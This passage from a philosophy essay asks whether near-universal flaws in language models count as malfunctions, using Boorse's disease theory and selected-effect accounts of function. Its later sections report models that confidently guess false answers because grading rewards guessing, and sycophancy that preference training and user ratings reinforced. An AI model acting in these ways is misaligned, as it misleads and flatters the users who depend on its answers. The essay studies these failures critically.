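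The clause is also hard to apply when everyone is affected, because calling something a limitation requires knowing what the body could do without the environmental agent, and a population in which everyone is exposed cannot show this. *Coronary atherosclerosis in indigenous South American Tsimane* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) provides a comparison. The Tsimane live in the Bolivian Amazon by farming, hunting, fishing and gathering. Kaplan and colleagues scanned the hearts of 705 Tsimane adults aged 40 to 94 for calcium in the coronary arteries, a sign of established atherosclerosis. They found none in 85% of them, and only 3% had scores above 100, a common threshold for moderate disease. Even among those over 75, about two thirds had no calcium. They concluded that the Tsimane had the lowest level of coronary artery disease ever reported for a population.

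This suggests that much of the atherosclerosis in richer countries is environmental, in which case the clause would make it a disease however common it became. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the study compared populations without changing anyone's way of life, and the Tsimane may also differ genetically. The environmental explanation may also not apply to the earliest stage of the disease. A textbook that Boorse quotes reports fatty streaks in the aortas of all children over ten, regardless of geography or environment. If so, advanced plaques in older Americans might count as an environmental disease under the clause, but the streaks from which plaques can develop would be normal for the species.

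### When the environment is the training data

Networks can pick up shared damage from outside too. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the spread of the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". It apparently arose when software digitising a 1950s paper joined words from two neighbouring columns. A mistranslation from Persian probably helped it spread, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost the same.

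They then gave language models passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

Under the environmental clause, this flaw is a malfunction even if every model has it, because it has an identifiable outside cause and a network that had never seen the phrase would presumably continue the passage better. The clause was meant for cases like this, and here it works better than comparing models with one another, which would show only that they agree.

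But the training data also supplies everything the network does well. Boorse can subtract polluted air and still have a working pair of lungs, whereas a network without any of its training data is a set of random numbers that can do nothing. Being caused by the data therefore cannot make a flaw external, because the data also causes the network's ability to spell.

A defender of the clause could ask about particular pieces of data instead. Let *D* be the training data, *z* some part of it, and *S*(*D*) the average score on a stated goal of networks trained on *D* with many different seeds. Then *z* is a harmful agent if

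*S*(*D* without *z*) > *S*(*D*)

The average is necessary because differences between seeds could hide the effect of removing a few pages. This test gives "external cause" a meaning even for a system that learns everything from data. The pages with the nonsense phrase are harmful agents for the goal of writing accurately about microscopy, and most other pages about microscopes are not.

But the test counts some ordinary data as harmful. Suppose a small model trains on French and Finnish and has too few parameters to learn both well. Removing some of the French might improve its Finnish. The French pages would then be an environmental injury to the model's Finnish, and perhaps vice versa. To avoid this, one would have to weigh the two languages against each other, which requires a judgement about what the model is for.

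The test also misses harm from missing data. A model mishandles an under-trained token because the token hardly ever appeared in training, so there is no page to remove. Medicine has similar cases, such as scurvy, which results from too little vitamin C. The phrase "environmental agents" fits a poison or a germ better than a missing vitamin. One could extend the clause to cover missing data, but every network lacks data that would have improved it, so nearly every limitation would count as an injury.

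Finally, the clause does not cover the equivalent of a universal genetic disease, in which all the networks in a class lose track of their instructions because of how their layers are arranged, not because of any piece of data. Even the nonsense phrase has a partly internal cause, since language models learn by predicting text, including its mistakes. Boorse said the distinction between internal and external causes was one of degree, but for bodies he could at least rely on a customary way of drawing it.

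### Calling the condition normal

Third, Boorse accepts that atherosclerosis is pathological only when it exceeds what is typical for a person's age, even if this contradicts medical texts. In *Boundaries of Disease*, Boorse (2023) still thinks this follows from his theory, because the process begins in everyone in childhood. High cholesterol could still be harmful on this view, since it could raise someone's atherosclerosis above the typical level for their age.

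Boorse has never used "normal" to mean "good" or "not worth treating", so this verdict is less callous about people with clogged arteries than it sounds. Being short or needing a lot of sleep is undesirable but not a disease. Doctors also treat conditions they don't regard as diseases, for instance when they prescribe contraceptives. In the 2023 paper, Boorse likewise agrees that lowering a patient's risk of a heart attack can justify treatment with drugs, but he denies that the risk is itself a disease.

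He also shows what can go wrong when the two questions merge. An official American report on cholesterol said doctors could extend drug treatment to people at lower risk as drug prices fell. Boorse points out that if we take the report to define a disease, whether a patient has it depends on how much it costs to cure. Using the word "disease" only for a fact about function avoids this result.

An engineer could likewise accept that losing track of instructions is normal for current language models and still try to prevent it. She does not need to call the flaw a malfunction to work on it.

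I think this is the best of the three replies, but it has a cost that Boorse's own framework makes visible.

Boorse has suggested building narrower, value-laden concepts on top of his own, such as "harmful disease" or "disease that insurance should cover", which he calls "disease-plus" concepts. Each picks out some of the conditions that already count as diseases, so none can include a condition that is normal under his theory. Someone who wants a list of near-universal flaws worth fixing has to start from something other than the theory.

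Acceptance also fits badly with an argument Boorse uses elsewhere. Jerome Wakefield, a critic of his theory, holds that a disorder must be harmful. Boorse replies that nobody in medicine would describe a person as in perfect health one moment and dropping dead the next, and that someone whose first symptom is a fatal heart attack had advanced heart disease all along. But if only age-excessive atherosclerosis is pathological, an 80-year-old who dies this way with arteries typical for his age had healthy arteries until the plaque ruptured. Boorse could say that people who die like this usually have worse arteries than their peers, but that is a guess about frequencies, and it may be false at ages when heart disease is a common cause of death.

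*Evolution, dysfunction and disease* objects to accepting the verdict on different grounds. The paper agrees that a philosophical theory may overrule medical opinion, but only for a reason that serves the purposes for which people want the concept. Osteoarthritis, which can cause severe pain and immobility, is a central example of pathology, and the only reason to call it normal at 80 is that the theory implies it. This objection seems fair for osteoarthritis, but it is less persuasive for conditions on which people have no settled view, where a theory has more room to decide.

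### Judging the old by the young

In 2014 Boorse considered a compromise in which all adults are judged by the standard of young adults. Osteoarthritis at 80 would then be a disease because it is rare at 20. Doctors already define osteoporosis, a loss of bone density, this way. Boorse explains that a woman over 50 has osteoporosis if her bone density is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for healthy young women, and the milder condition osteopenia if it is between 1 and 2.5 below. Together the two conditions affect 56% of women over 50. A cut-off one standard deviation below these women's own mean could flag at most half of them, so taking the mean from a different group removes the prevalence ceiling.

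*Evolution, dysfunction and disease* replies that the only apparent reason for choosing young adults is to save some intuitions, and that the choice would make much of normal childhood and ageing pathological. Boorse's 2023 version avoids the problem with childhood because it would count only declines after maturity. But it would seem to make menopause pathological, since fertility declines then. Later in the 2023 paper, Boorse criticises a rival definition of disease partly because it counts menopause as a malady.

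The philosopher Gunnar De Winter gives a different reason for a broad reference class. According to Al-Juhany (2025), in *Why We Should Not Characterize Aging as a Disease*, De Winter worries that if age groups are allowed, nothing prevents ever smaller groups based on diet or place, which would be uninformative. De Winter therefore compares old people with adults in general. Al-Juhany replies that whether a group is informative depends on what one wants to know. For example, someone studying how diet affects health would want to compare vegans with vegans.

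It is hard to say what would correspond to a young adult in a network. A body matures at roughly the same age whatever anyone decides, but a training run ends when its developers stop it. The last checkpoint may be the best at one task and worse than an earlier checkpoint at another. An engineer could use the best checkpoint for each task as the standard, which would detect abilities the network had gained and then lost, but not a flaw present at every checkpoint.

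## Repairs that add a longer history or the consequences of poor performance

Like taking the standard from young adults, three other proposals keep statistics in the theory but make it depend less on the present population. They are Kraemer's theory, Schwartz's appeal to consequences, and Hausman's account in *Health and Functional Efficiency* (2014). In Hausman's account, statistics only have to identify an adequate level of performance, and the rest relies on comparisons of efficiency.

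Calibration in language models is a good test of all three. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. They then post-train it to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after post-training.

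One common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To find it, sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group. Suppose a model answers 600 questions with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and answers another 400 with 70% confidence and gets 60% right. Its error is

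0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13

Suppose that 90 out of 100 released models have an error of 0.13, while the other ten, and the pretrained checkpoints of all 100, have an error of 0.02. (These numbers are invented, and one report about GPT-4 does not show how common the loss is.) The 90 models are only a third of a standard deviation worse than the mean, like the 90 in a hundred that could not add, so nothing seems wrong with them when they are compared only with other released models.

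### Adding earlier generations

Kraemer keeps a cut-off at two standard deviations, but he also considers generations in which a trait never has occasion to perform its function. He says the trait keeps its function as long as it would typically have performed it if the occasion had arisen. So if a whole generation avoided infection, its immune cells would still have the function of fighting infections.

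That handles the case where no one has needed the function. In an epidemic, however, the function is needed and the part fails to perform it. The obvious statistical solution is to include earlier generations in the reference class.

Suppose the class covers the last 50 generations, all of the same size, and a new disease blinds everyone in the latest one. Blind eyes then make up 2% of the class, and their performance is seven standard deviations below the mean. Eyes in the class still typically contribute sight, so seeing remains their function, and every living person's eyes are malfunctioning. This answers both versions of the objection.

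But this answer fails if the disease persists. The tenth blind generation brings the share of blind eyes to 20%, the prevalence ceiling, and the rule no longer flags them. After more than 25 blind generations, most eyes in the class cannot see, so seeing is no longer typical and blindness has become normal simply because the epidemic lasted.

A reference class that covers a longer history would delay the point at which a common malfunction counts as normal, but the class can't be extended indefinitely. Distant ancestors of humans made their own vitamin C, so if the class included enough of them, our inability to make it would count as a disease. A condition that was always present counts as normal however long the class is. This is the right result for our inability to regrow limbs, which every human ancestor in the class shared. In *Malfunctions and teleology*, Casini (2017) discusses Kraemer's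 theory among other recent attempts to rescue the statistical account, and concludes by rejecting the project of explaining functions statistically.

Some generations contain more models than others. If the number of models released doubles every year, the latest year's models make up about half of all models ever released. The frequency of a flaw introduced in all of that year's models would immediately exceed the 20% ceiling, even with every earlier model included.

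The calibration example has a similar problem. Adding the 100 pretrained checkpoints to the 100 released models gives a class of 200, of which 90 (45%) are badly calibrated. These are about 1.1 standard deviations worse than the mean, so they still pass. Adding three more checkpoints from late in each model's pretraining, all with an error of 0.02, brings the class to 500. Only 18% are then badly calibrated, and they are 2.1 standard deviations worse than the mean, so the rule flags them. Whether a model malfunctions would then depend on how many checkpoints the developer happened to save.

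Leaving the released models out of the class that sets the standard works better. The pretrained checkpoints alone have a mean error of 0.02, and all 90 flawed models are far worse. An engineer can also compare each model with the checkpoint it came from, which shows that the error rose from 0.02 to 0.13 in 90 cases and stayed the same in ten. This comparison doesn't limit how many models can count as malfunctioning, because the flawed models no longer affect the standard.

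However, the same comparison also detects losses that developers wanted. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including the start of a recipe for poison, so developers post-train it to refuse to write such recipes. The released model has then lost an ability that its pretrained checkpoint had. Similarly, a healthy frog has lost the tail it had as a tadpole. A comparison with the past can show that something has changed, but we need a further reason to call the change damage.

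### Letting consequences move the cut-off

The consequences of the change might supply that reason. Schwartz adds an axis to Boorse's efficiency curve to show how bad the consequences of each level of efficiency are. The cut-off moves up if they are severe, so that more of the population counts as dysfunctional, and down if they are slight, perhaps so far that nobody does. This also solves the problem of healthy populations, since a young man with the weakest heart in a healthy group counts as functioning normally if his heart pumps all the blood he needs.

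Schwartz supports this with a thought experiment about two areas of the brain, A1 and A2, that help coordinate movement. Everyone loses cells in both areas every year, and in any age group the number of remaining cells follows a bell curve. Among 70-year-old men, the lowest 30% for A1 have symptoms of moderate Parkinson's disease, while only the lowest 2% for A2 have symptoms. Schwartz thinks biologists would call 30% of the A1 areas dysfunctional but only 2% of the A2 areas. This seems right, and frequency cannot explain the difference, because efficiency has the same distribution in both areas.

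The approach needs a rule about which consequences matter. Schwartz counts only effects that significantly diminish an activity of the organism, or of one of its parts, that has been standard in the species for a long time. Counting only reduced survival and reproduction would be too narrow, since a person who cannot speak may live as long and have as many children as anyone else in a society that gives enough support. Counting everything that people dislike would be too broad, since a vain man might be upset that his ejection fraction is only 50% even though his heart is not dysfunctional. Schwartz admits that his rule gives no exact cut-off and that some arbitrariness will remain.

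Moving the cut-off also doesn't help when a part has stopped performing its function in almost everyone. Schwartz says that explaining why such a part still has its function is a separate task, which requires changing the clause that defines functions.

Schwartz's restriction to long-standing activities brings history in again, and he says that natural selection will usually, and perhaps always, have acted on these activities. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* therefore argues that his theory no longer relies on statistics and is now close to the selected-effect account. The paper takes this as a sign of how thoroughly philosophers of medicine had dismissed that account, since one of its critics could reinvent it without noticing.

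The charge is partly fair. Statistics play no role in the example of the two brain areas, where the symptoms alone determine the percentages. But Schwartz also discusses liver cells that have lost most of their ability to carry out a certain detoxification, with no effect on the liver as a whole. If people typically have a few such cells, he sees little reason to call the cells dysfunctional. If only 2% of people have them, perhaps because of a virus, he thinks the cells are dysfunctional. Since the cells perform equally badly in both cases, his judgment depends on how common it is to have them.

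Schwartz's test also differs from a test of past selection, because an activity can be standard for a very long time without selection having favoured it. Hearts have thumped for as long as they have pumped, so a heart that pumped perfectly in silence would lack something long standard in the species. Schwartz can avoid calling it dysfunctional by appealing to Boorse's second clause, because heart sounds contribute nothing to survival or reproduction. His theory thus combines present contributions, past prevalence and consequences. A defender of the selected-effect account could reply that appealing to past selection gives the same results more simply, and explains why the three tend to go together.

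Schwartz (2014), in *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory*, treats definitions of disease as proposals for how to use the word in future. On this view, resembling a rival does not count against a definition, and it is reasonable to ask which definition is easier to apply. His own has an advantage for networks because an engineer can run old checkpoints to see what they could do without finding out why training gave them those abilities.

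The consequences of poor calibration depend on who uses the confidence figures. Suppose a hospital has a model answer questions about drug doses, and staff check only the answers with less than 95% confidence. Of the 600 unchecked answers in the example, a calibrated model would get about 30 wrong, but this one gets 120 wrong. That is serious enough to move the cut-off for malfunction, so all 90 models could count as malfunctioning even though they are the large majority. If the same model writes dialogue for a computer game, nobody looks at its confidence figures, so the loss of calibration does no harm.

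Schwartz would presumably not want the verdict to vary between users, and his restriction to long-standing activities prevents this. He says that the liver cells' inability to do what such cells have always done is itself a negative consequence, even if the liver is unaffected. Likewise, if giving calibrated probabilities has long been standard among language models, losing this ability counts against a model whether or not anyone uses the probabilities. But continuing any text has been standard among pretrained models for just as long. Under the restriction that excludes the vain man's complaint, a refusal to write the poison recipe would therefore also count as a bad consequence.

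One could reply that released models are a separate kind with their own standard activities, including refusing such requests. But then the history of pretrained models no longer shows that calibration is standard for released ones. If released models have always been badly calibrated, their poor calibration isn't a loss of normal function by the standards of their own kind.

### Starting from the median

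Hausman agrees with Schwartz that frequency does not make a condition pathological, but denies that this refutes Boorse. He reads Boorse as needing a measure of efficiency before using any statistics, because nobody can count the people at each level of efficiency until those levels are defined.

Hausman uses Boorse's example of the thyroid gland, whose hormones do harm at levels that are too high or too low, no matter how many people have such levels. Statistics cannot determine whether Jack's overactive thyroid is working better or worse than Jill's underactive one. To compare them, a physiologist has to know how well each serves the body's goals. Hausman defines one set of capacities as more efficient than another, with respect to a goal, if it makes the system more likely to achieve that goal, assuming that the other parts are working adequately.

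Hausman then uses statistics only once, to identify the median level of efficiency as adequate. A part is pathological if it is appreciably less efficient than the median. The median must come from a "benchmark" environment, one that is widespread, long-lasting and stable and in which the species can thrive. If everyone in some place had rickets for lack of vitamin D, rickets would be typical there but still pathological, because that place is not a benchmark environment. This is rather like adding earlier generations, except that the healthy comparison comes from another place instead of another time.

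Within a single population, at most about half the models can count as malfunctioning under a standard based on the median. Suppose that only 45 of the 100 released models had lost their calibration. The median error would be 0.02, and all 45 would count as malfunctioning. If ten more developers then adopted the same post-training method, 55 models would have an error of 0.13. That would become the median, and none of the 55 would count as malfunctioning, even though the first 45 had not changed.

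Hausman presents the median standard as the best interpretation of Boorse but does not accept it himself. In his own view, the best possible performance defines health if it is readily attainable, even if it is rare, as with teeth that have no decay. A level of functioning that seriously threatens the body's goals, as paralysis and severe diarrhoea do, is pathological however common it is, as long as levels that serve those goals are not extremely rare. The median is needed only for cases that neither condition settles. Schwartz (2014) suggests that Hausman's approach might save the statistical theory from having to call long-prevalent diseases normal.

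Thorell (2021), in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency*, notes that the standard of what is readily attainable allows more than half of a reference class to fall short, so it sets no upper limit on how common malfunction can be. But Thorell also objects that Hausman's definition of efficiency only ranks things. We may be able to use it to identify the best and worst of three hearts, but not to measure how far apart they are, which we would need to do to call one "much worse than the standard". Thorell instead proposes measuring how much the life expectancy of a standard organism for the reference class would change if it had the way the part being assessed responds to every possible situation.

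The objection is easy to answer for calibration, because calibration error is a number. A model with an error of 0.13 is worse than one with an error of 0.02 by 0.11. An engineer would still have to decide how large a difference is "appreciable".

The 90 models have something wrong with them by Hausman's standard, since ten released models have kept a calibration error of 0.02. This is good evidence that a model can go through post-training without losing its calibration. But if none of the 100 had stayed calibrated, only the pretrained checkpoints would have an error of 0.02, and it would be unclear whether released models could readily attain it. Perhaps a developer could preserve calibration only by making the model worse at following instructions. Hausman's example avoids this difficulty, because people give up little of importance to keep their teeth healthy. When the sacrifice is greater,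 calling a level "readily attainable" involves a judgement about which sacrifices are worth making, and that judgement can't be derived from the median or the efficiency scale.

### A flaw that every ancestor had

Pretrained checkpoints are useful in this example because they didn't have the flaw, but another flaw might have been present from the start. A language model learns from text collected before a certain date, and some of the facts in that text later change. Suppose that every current model names the former holder of some office with 95% confidence after a successor has taken over. Suppose also that all earlier models and their checkpoints made the same kind of mistake about changes in their own time.

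Including earlier generations does not help, since they all had the flaw, and comparing a model with its own pretrained checkpoint shows no change. On Schwartz's approach, the flaw's consequences, however serious, do not diminish any activity that was ever standard among language models. The median level of performance is itself the flawed level. Hausman's two extra conditions don't apply either, since no model's performance shows that a better level is readily attainable, and levels that would serve the goal are absent, not just rare. Under all these repairs, the flaw therefore counts as a normal limitation, like the human inability to regrow a limb.

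Another proposal avoids comparing individuals. Schramme (2021), in *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, argues that the parts of an organism form a system in which each function helps to maintain others. How well a part must work depends on what the functions at the next level need from it, and ultimately on what it takes to maintain the whole organism. A heart, for example, must pump enough blood for the organs it supplies, regardless of how well other hearts pump.

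For bodies, such a threshold probably can't reveal a flaw that every ancestor had. If no ancestor reached a certain level and they all still lived and reproduced, that level was not necessary for maintaining them.

A neural network can be part of a larger system that has never worked properly. Imagine a service that answers legal questions and passes the doubtful ones to a lawyer. To decide which are doubtful, it needs a model with a calibration error below 0.05 on questions about recent changes in the law. If no model has ever achieved this, every model fails to do what the service needs. But unlike an organism's needs, this requirement exists only because someone decided what the service should do, so the standard that every model fails to meet is part of a design.

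## The selected-effect view, which judges a network by what training favoured

Like a design, past selection sets a standard that every member of a class can fail to meet. The selected-effect account uses this standard. In *A Domino Theory of Disease*, Fagerberg (2024) counts an effect as a function of a trait if natural selection favoured the trait in recent evolutionary history because earlier traits in its lineage had that effect and it raised their owners' fitness.

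The selected-effect view gives a simple answer to the problem of epidemics. Suppose a virus weakened every living heart tomorrow. Ancestral hearts would still have pumped, and their pumping would still explain why people have hearts, so every living heart would be malfunctioning. The view doesn't define normal function by a population mean, so it sets no limit on how common a malfunction can be. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* adds that the view doesn't need Boorse's reference classes either, because the relevant group is the lineage in the trait's evolutionary explanation, which biologists don't choose by convention.

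### How recent the selection must be

Most defenders of the selected-effect view now hold a "modern history" version, on which a trait's function depends on the selection that has recently maintained it, not the selection that first produced it. The human appendix, for example, is a reduced form of an organ that houses cellulose-digesting bacteria in herbivores, but nobody thinks a human appendix is failing because it digests no cellulose.

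However, this version can answer the objection from epidemics only for a limited time. Selection maintains sight only while some eyes see better than others and their owners leave more descendants. If everyone had been blind for long enough, there would be no recent selection for seeing, and eyes would be in the same position as the appendix. Unlike a statistical account that includes earlier generations, this version doesn't depend on how many eyes are blind, but its grounds for calling them malfunctioning still weaken as more time passes since the last sighted generation.

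Boorse objected that the theory doesn't specify how long a trait takes to lose its function. Some moths' pale colour camouflaged them against clean bark until soot blackened the trees, and he asked when the colour stopped having that function. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* replies that functions change gradually and that biologists are used to vague boundaries. That seems a fair answer to the worry about vagueness, but it means accepting that a widespread malfunction no longer counts as a malfunction once it has lasted long enough.

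For a network, "recent" has to mean some stretch of training, and the choice of stretch can determine whether the network counts as malfunctioning. Pretraining favours calibration, because a model that gives the wrong probabilities for the next token has a larger error. Post-training may do nothing to maintain it. If the whole run counts, a model that lost its calibration in post-training is malfunctioning, even if every released model lost it too. If only the last phase counts and it did nothing to maintain calibration, then calibration is a former function, like digesting cellulose for the human appendix, and losing it is not a malfunction.

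### What gradient descent does

All this assumes that training is a kind of selection. The standard method, gradient descent, works on one network at a time. It measures the network's error on a batch of data, known as the loss, and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

*s* → *s* − *η*∇*L*

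where *s* is the list of parameters, ∇*L* is the list of slopes and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 1, the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves *w* to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. It does this without creating and rejecting a rival network with *w* = 0.6. An evolutionary algorithm, by contrast, might make a hundred copies of the network, change each at random and keep the best.

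*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection and suggests that the resulting weights encode the functions they were selected for. But it calls the direction of change the "crucial disanalogy", since mutations are random and weight changes are not. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates the random variation at the start of training. On its account, a large network begins with many random weight patterns, and gradient descent strengthens those that reduce the error while others diminish.

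*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the selected-effect view, arguing that adaptation requires neither a population nor reproduction. Someone trying one random combination a second on a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each would need about 10²⁵ years to find the right one. If they stopped spinning each wheel once it showed the right letter, they would need no more than about ten minutes on average, even with only one lock.

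Arthur calls this cumulative selection and gives three conditions for it: a system's features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. Gradient descent seems to meet these conditions. Its steps vary because each batch is a random sample of the data. Parameters far from an optimum change quickly while those near one barely move, and a small learning rate keeps successive states similar. Arthur admits that the gradient biases the variation, but thinks counting biased searches as cumulative selection does little harm, since selective breeding also controls variation.

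The comparison with breeding is not quite right, because a breeder chooses among animals that exist. The three conditions also look too weak to give anything a function. A bead sliding down the inside of a bowl of syrup moves fast where the side is steep and slowly near the bottom. If it is also jostled at random, it meets all three conditions, but it hasn't malfunctioned if it sticks halfway down. This is not an objection to the paper, because Arthur offers the conditions as an explanation of adaptation, but a selected-effect theorist needs more than these conditions to account for function.

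A better argument starts from what selection was supposed to explain, which is why something is there. People have hearts partly because of what earlier hearts did. Similarly, an attention head that copies names from earlier in a text probably does so because copying names lowered the loss. Its past effects explain why it is there, even though it never had a rival. But past effects also explain the position of a screw that a mechanic kept turning until the engine ran smoothly. If past usefulness is enough for selection without rivals, it is hard to see how selection differs from this kind of design.

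### Retention without reproduction

The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed a wider theory that still requires rival traits but doesn't require them to reproduce. On his generalised selected-effects theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused its differential reproduction, or its differential retention, in a population. Most brain cells don't reproduce, but some connections between them outlast others because of what they do. An infant may find that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one, and keep the piercing cry. Garson thinks the piercing cry gains a function because, as in natural selection, its effect explains why the infant still has it.

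Critics reply that this view gives functions to rocks. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they resist erosion, but no one thinks a rock that wears away has malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the rocks aren't a population, since one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. The critics then gave examples in which rocks grind one another down, in a pile, a rockfall and a tumbling machine. Garson's revised theory requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. This excludes rocks in a tumbler, which don't use anything up. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises the same objection about living things, which might gain functions by competing with other species.

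Another objection is that the theory can make one effect both a function and a dysfunction. If drug use strengthened certain brain connections at the expense of others, seeking drugs could be the function of those connections. But the same brain region may have evolved to restrain impulses, so seeking drugs would also be a dysfunction. Garson accepts such conflicts and notes that the traditional theory allows them too, when selection among individuals opposes selection among groups.

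Gradient descent on a single network doesn't obviously satisfy the revised theory. The best candidates for a population are the network's own components. Once one component has removed an error, the gradient that would have built another to do the same job shrinks, so the remaining error is a little like a shared resource. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a component tends to fade unless it keeps reducing the loss. This fits the modern-history version well, though an error is a resource only in a loose sense.

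Post-training often provides a clearer case of selection than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so an answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. Gradient updates still change the network, but here they favour some behaviours over rivals that the model actually produced. Developers also compare whole networks when they keep one checkpoint and discard the rest. So even someone who denies that pretraining is selection can accept that some of a released model's behaviours have selected effects.

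### Why guessing pays

Confident false answers, often called hallucinations, are a good test because nearly every language model gives some. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains them in two stages.

The first stage is pretraining. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. These particular mistakes are a by-product of learning to produce plausible text, not something training favoured.

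The second stage explains why post-training doesn't remove them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. A model that knows nothing about 365 people's birthdays can expect one point if it guesses a date for each of them, along with 364 false statements. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

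OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, published an example with the paper. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model had higher accuracy but made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

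Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

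The argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how much it has changed any particular network. A benchmark score doesn't alter parameters by itself, but it matters if developers use similar grading as a reward in training or use benchmarks to choose which checkpoint to release. Where they do, the modern-history version awkwardly implies that guessing when unsure is a function of whatever part of the network produces the guesses. Pretraining produced the habit as a by-product, but later grading maintained it because guesses sometimes score, and on this version maintenance determines function.

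Falsehood is not a function on this view, because training doesn't reward false answers. False answers are like the many sperm that never reach an egg. Each fails to have the effect for which selection favoured its type, but the system that produces them may be working just as selection shaped it to work.

Fagerberg distinguishes dysfunction from mismatch. A gosling that hatches beside a fox may become attached to the fox. Its imprinting mechanism is doing its job, which is to attach the gosling to the first large moving thing it meets, but the surroundings differ from those in which the mechanism evolved. Likewise, a model that learned to answer in exams where errors carried no penalty may do harm in a hospital, where errors have serious consequences. On this account, the model is mismatched to its setting rather than malfunctioning.

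### Why agreement pays

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for advice and on accounts of personal conflicts in which the user was clearly in the wrong. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. When the researchers presented the same moral conflict from each side, in 48% of cases the models told both sides that they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

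There is good evidence that training favours this kind of sycophancy. The *ELEPHANT* study also examined datasets of human preferences, which developers use to train models, and found that they reward it. In the 2026 study, participants rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted them more, even though these answers left them less willing to repair their quarrels.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it after trials with a small number of users went well. So people's approval probably favoured the trait twice, in the training signal and in the choice of which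 version to release.

A small preference can have a large effect over many rounds. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users with probability *q*, and each round of training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by *a* and of disagreeing answers by *d*. After one round, the probability of agreement is

*q*′ = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

Biologists use the same formula for two types of asexual organism with fitnesses *a* and *d*. If *q* starts at 50% and agreement has an advantage of only 10%, the model agrees about 87% of the time after 20 rounds. Real training is more complicated, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar condition for it. Agreement initially increases if the starting model's answers that agree with the user tend to receive a higher learned reward than its other answers.

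If training favoured a mechanism because it made models agree with users, the selected-effect account can call agreeing with users that mechanism's function. In that case, the account doesn't help a critic who rejects Boorse's averages in order to call a near-universal flaw a malfunction. Boorse would call the sycophantic models normal because most models are like them. On the selected-effect account they would be normal even if they were rare, and a model that had lost the habit through damage would be malfunctioning.

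Kingma raised a similar problem about people. According to *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, she objects that selection may have favoured some traits that are now disorders, such as excessive violence or attention-seeking. The paper replies that these are either not diseases or are disputed cases, which a theory may settle. A defender could likewise say that sycophancy is undesirable without being a malfunction. This is consistent, but very close to Boorse's own reply about atherosclerosis.

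### Whether training favoured something narrower

A defender may deny that training selected for the flaw. Perhaps it selected for accuracy or helpfulness, and guessing and flattery came along with them. Biologists distinguish selection *for* a property from selection *of* the things that have it. If a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls are green, it selects green balls, but it selects them for being small.

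Some work on meaning in language models supports this reply. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pretraining responds only to the probabilities of words, whereas human raters reject an inappropriate answer because it is inappropriate. Appropriateness therefore helps explain why the tuned model behaves as it does. *Are language models rational?* (2024) holds that fine-tuning can select a model's internal states because they contribute to truthfulness, which makes truth part of the standard for judging them. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that tuning a model towards outputs labelled as true could give it functions that concern the world and not just text.

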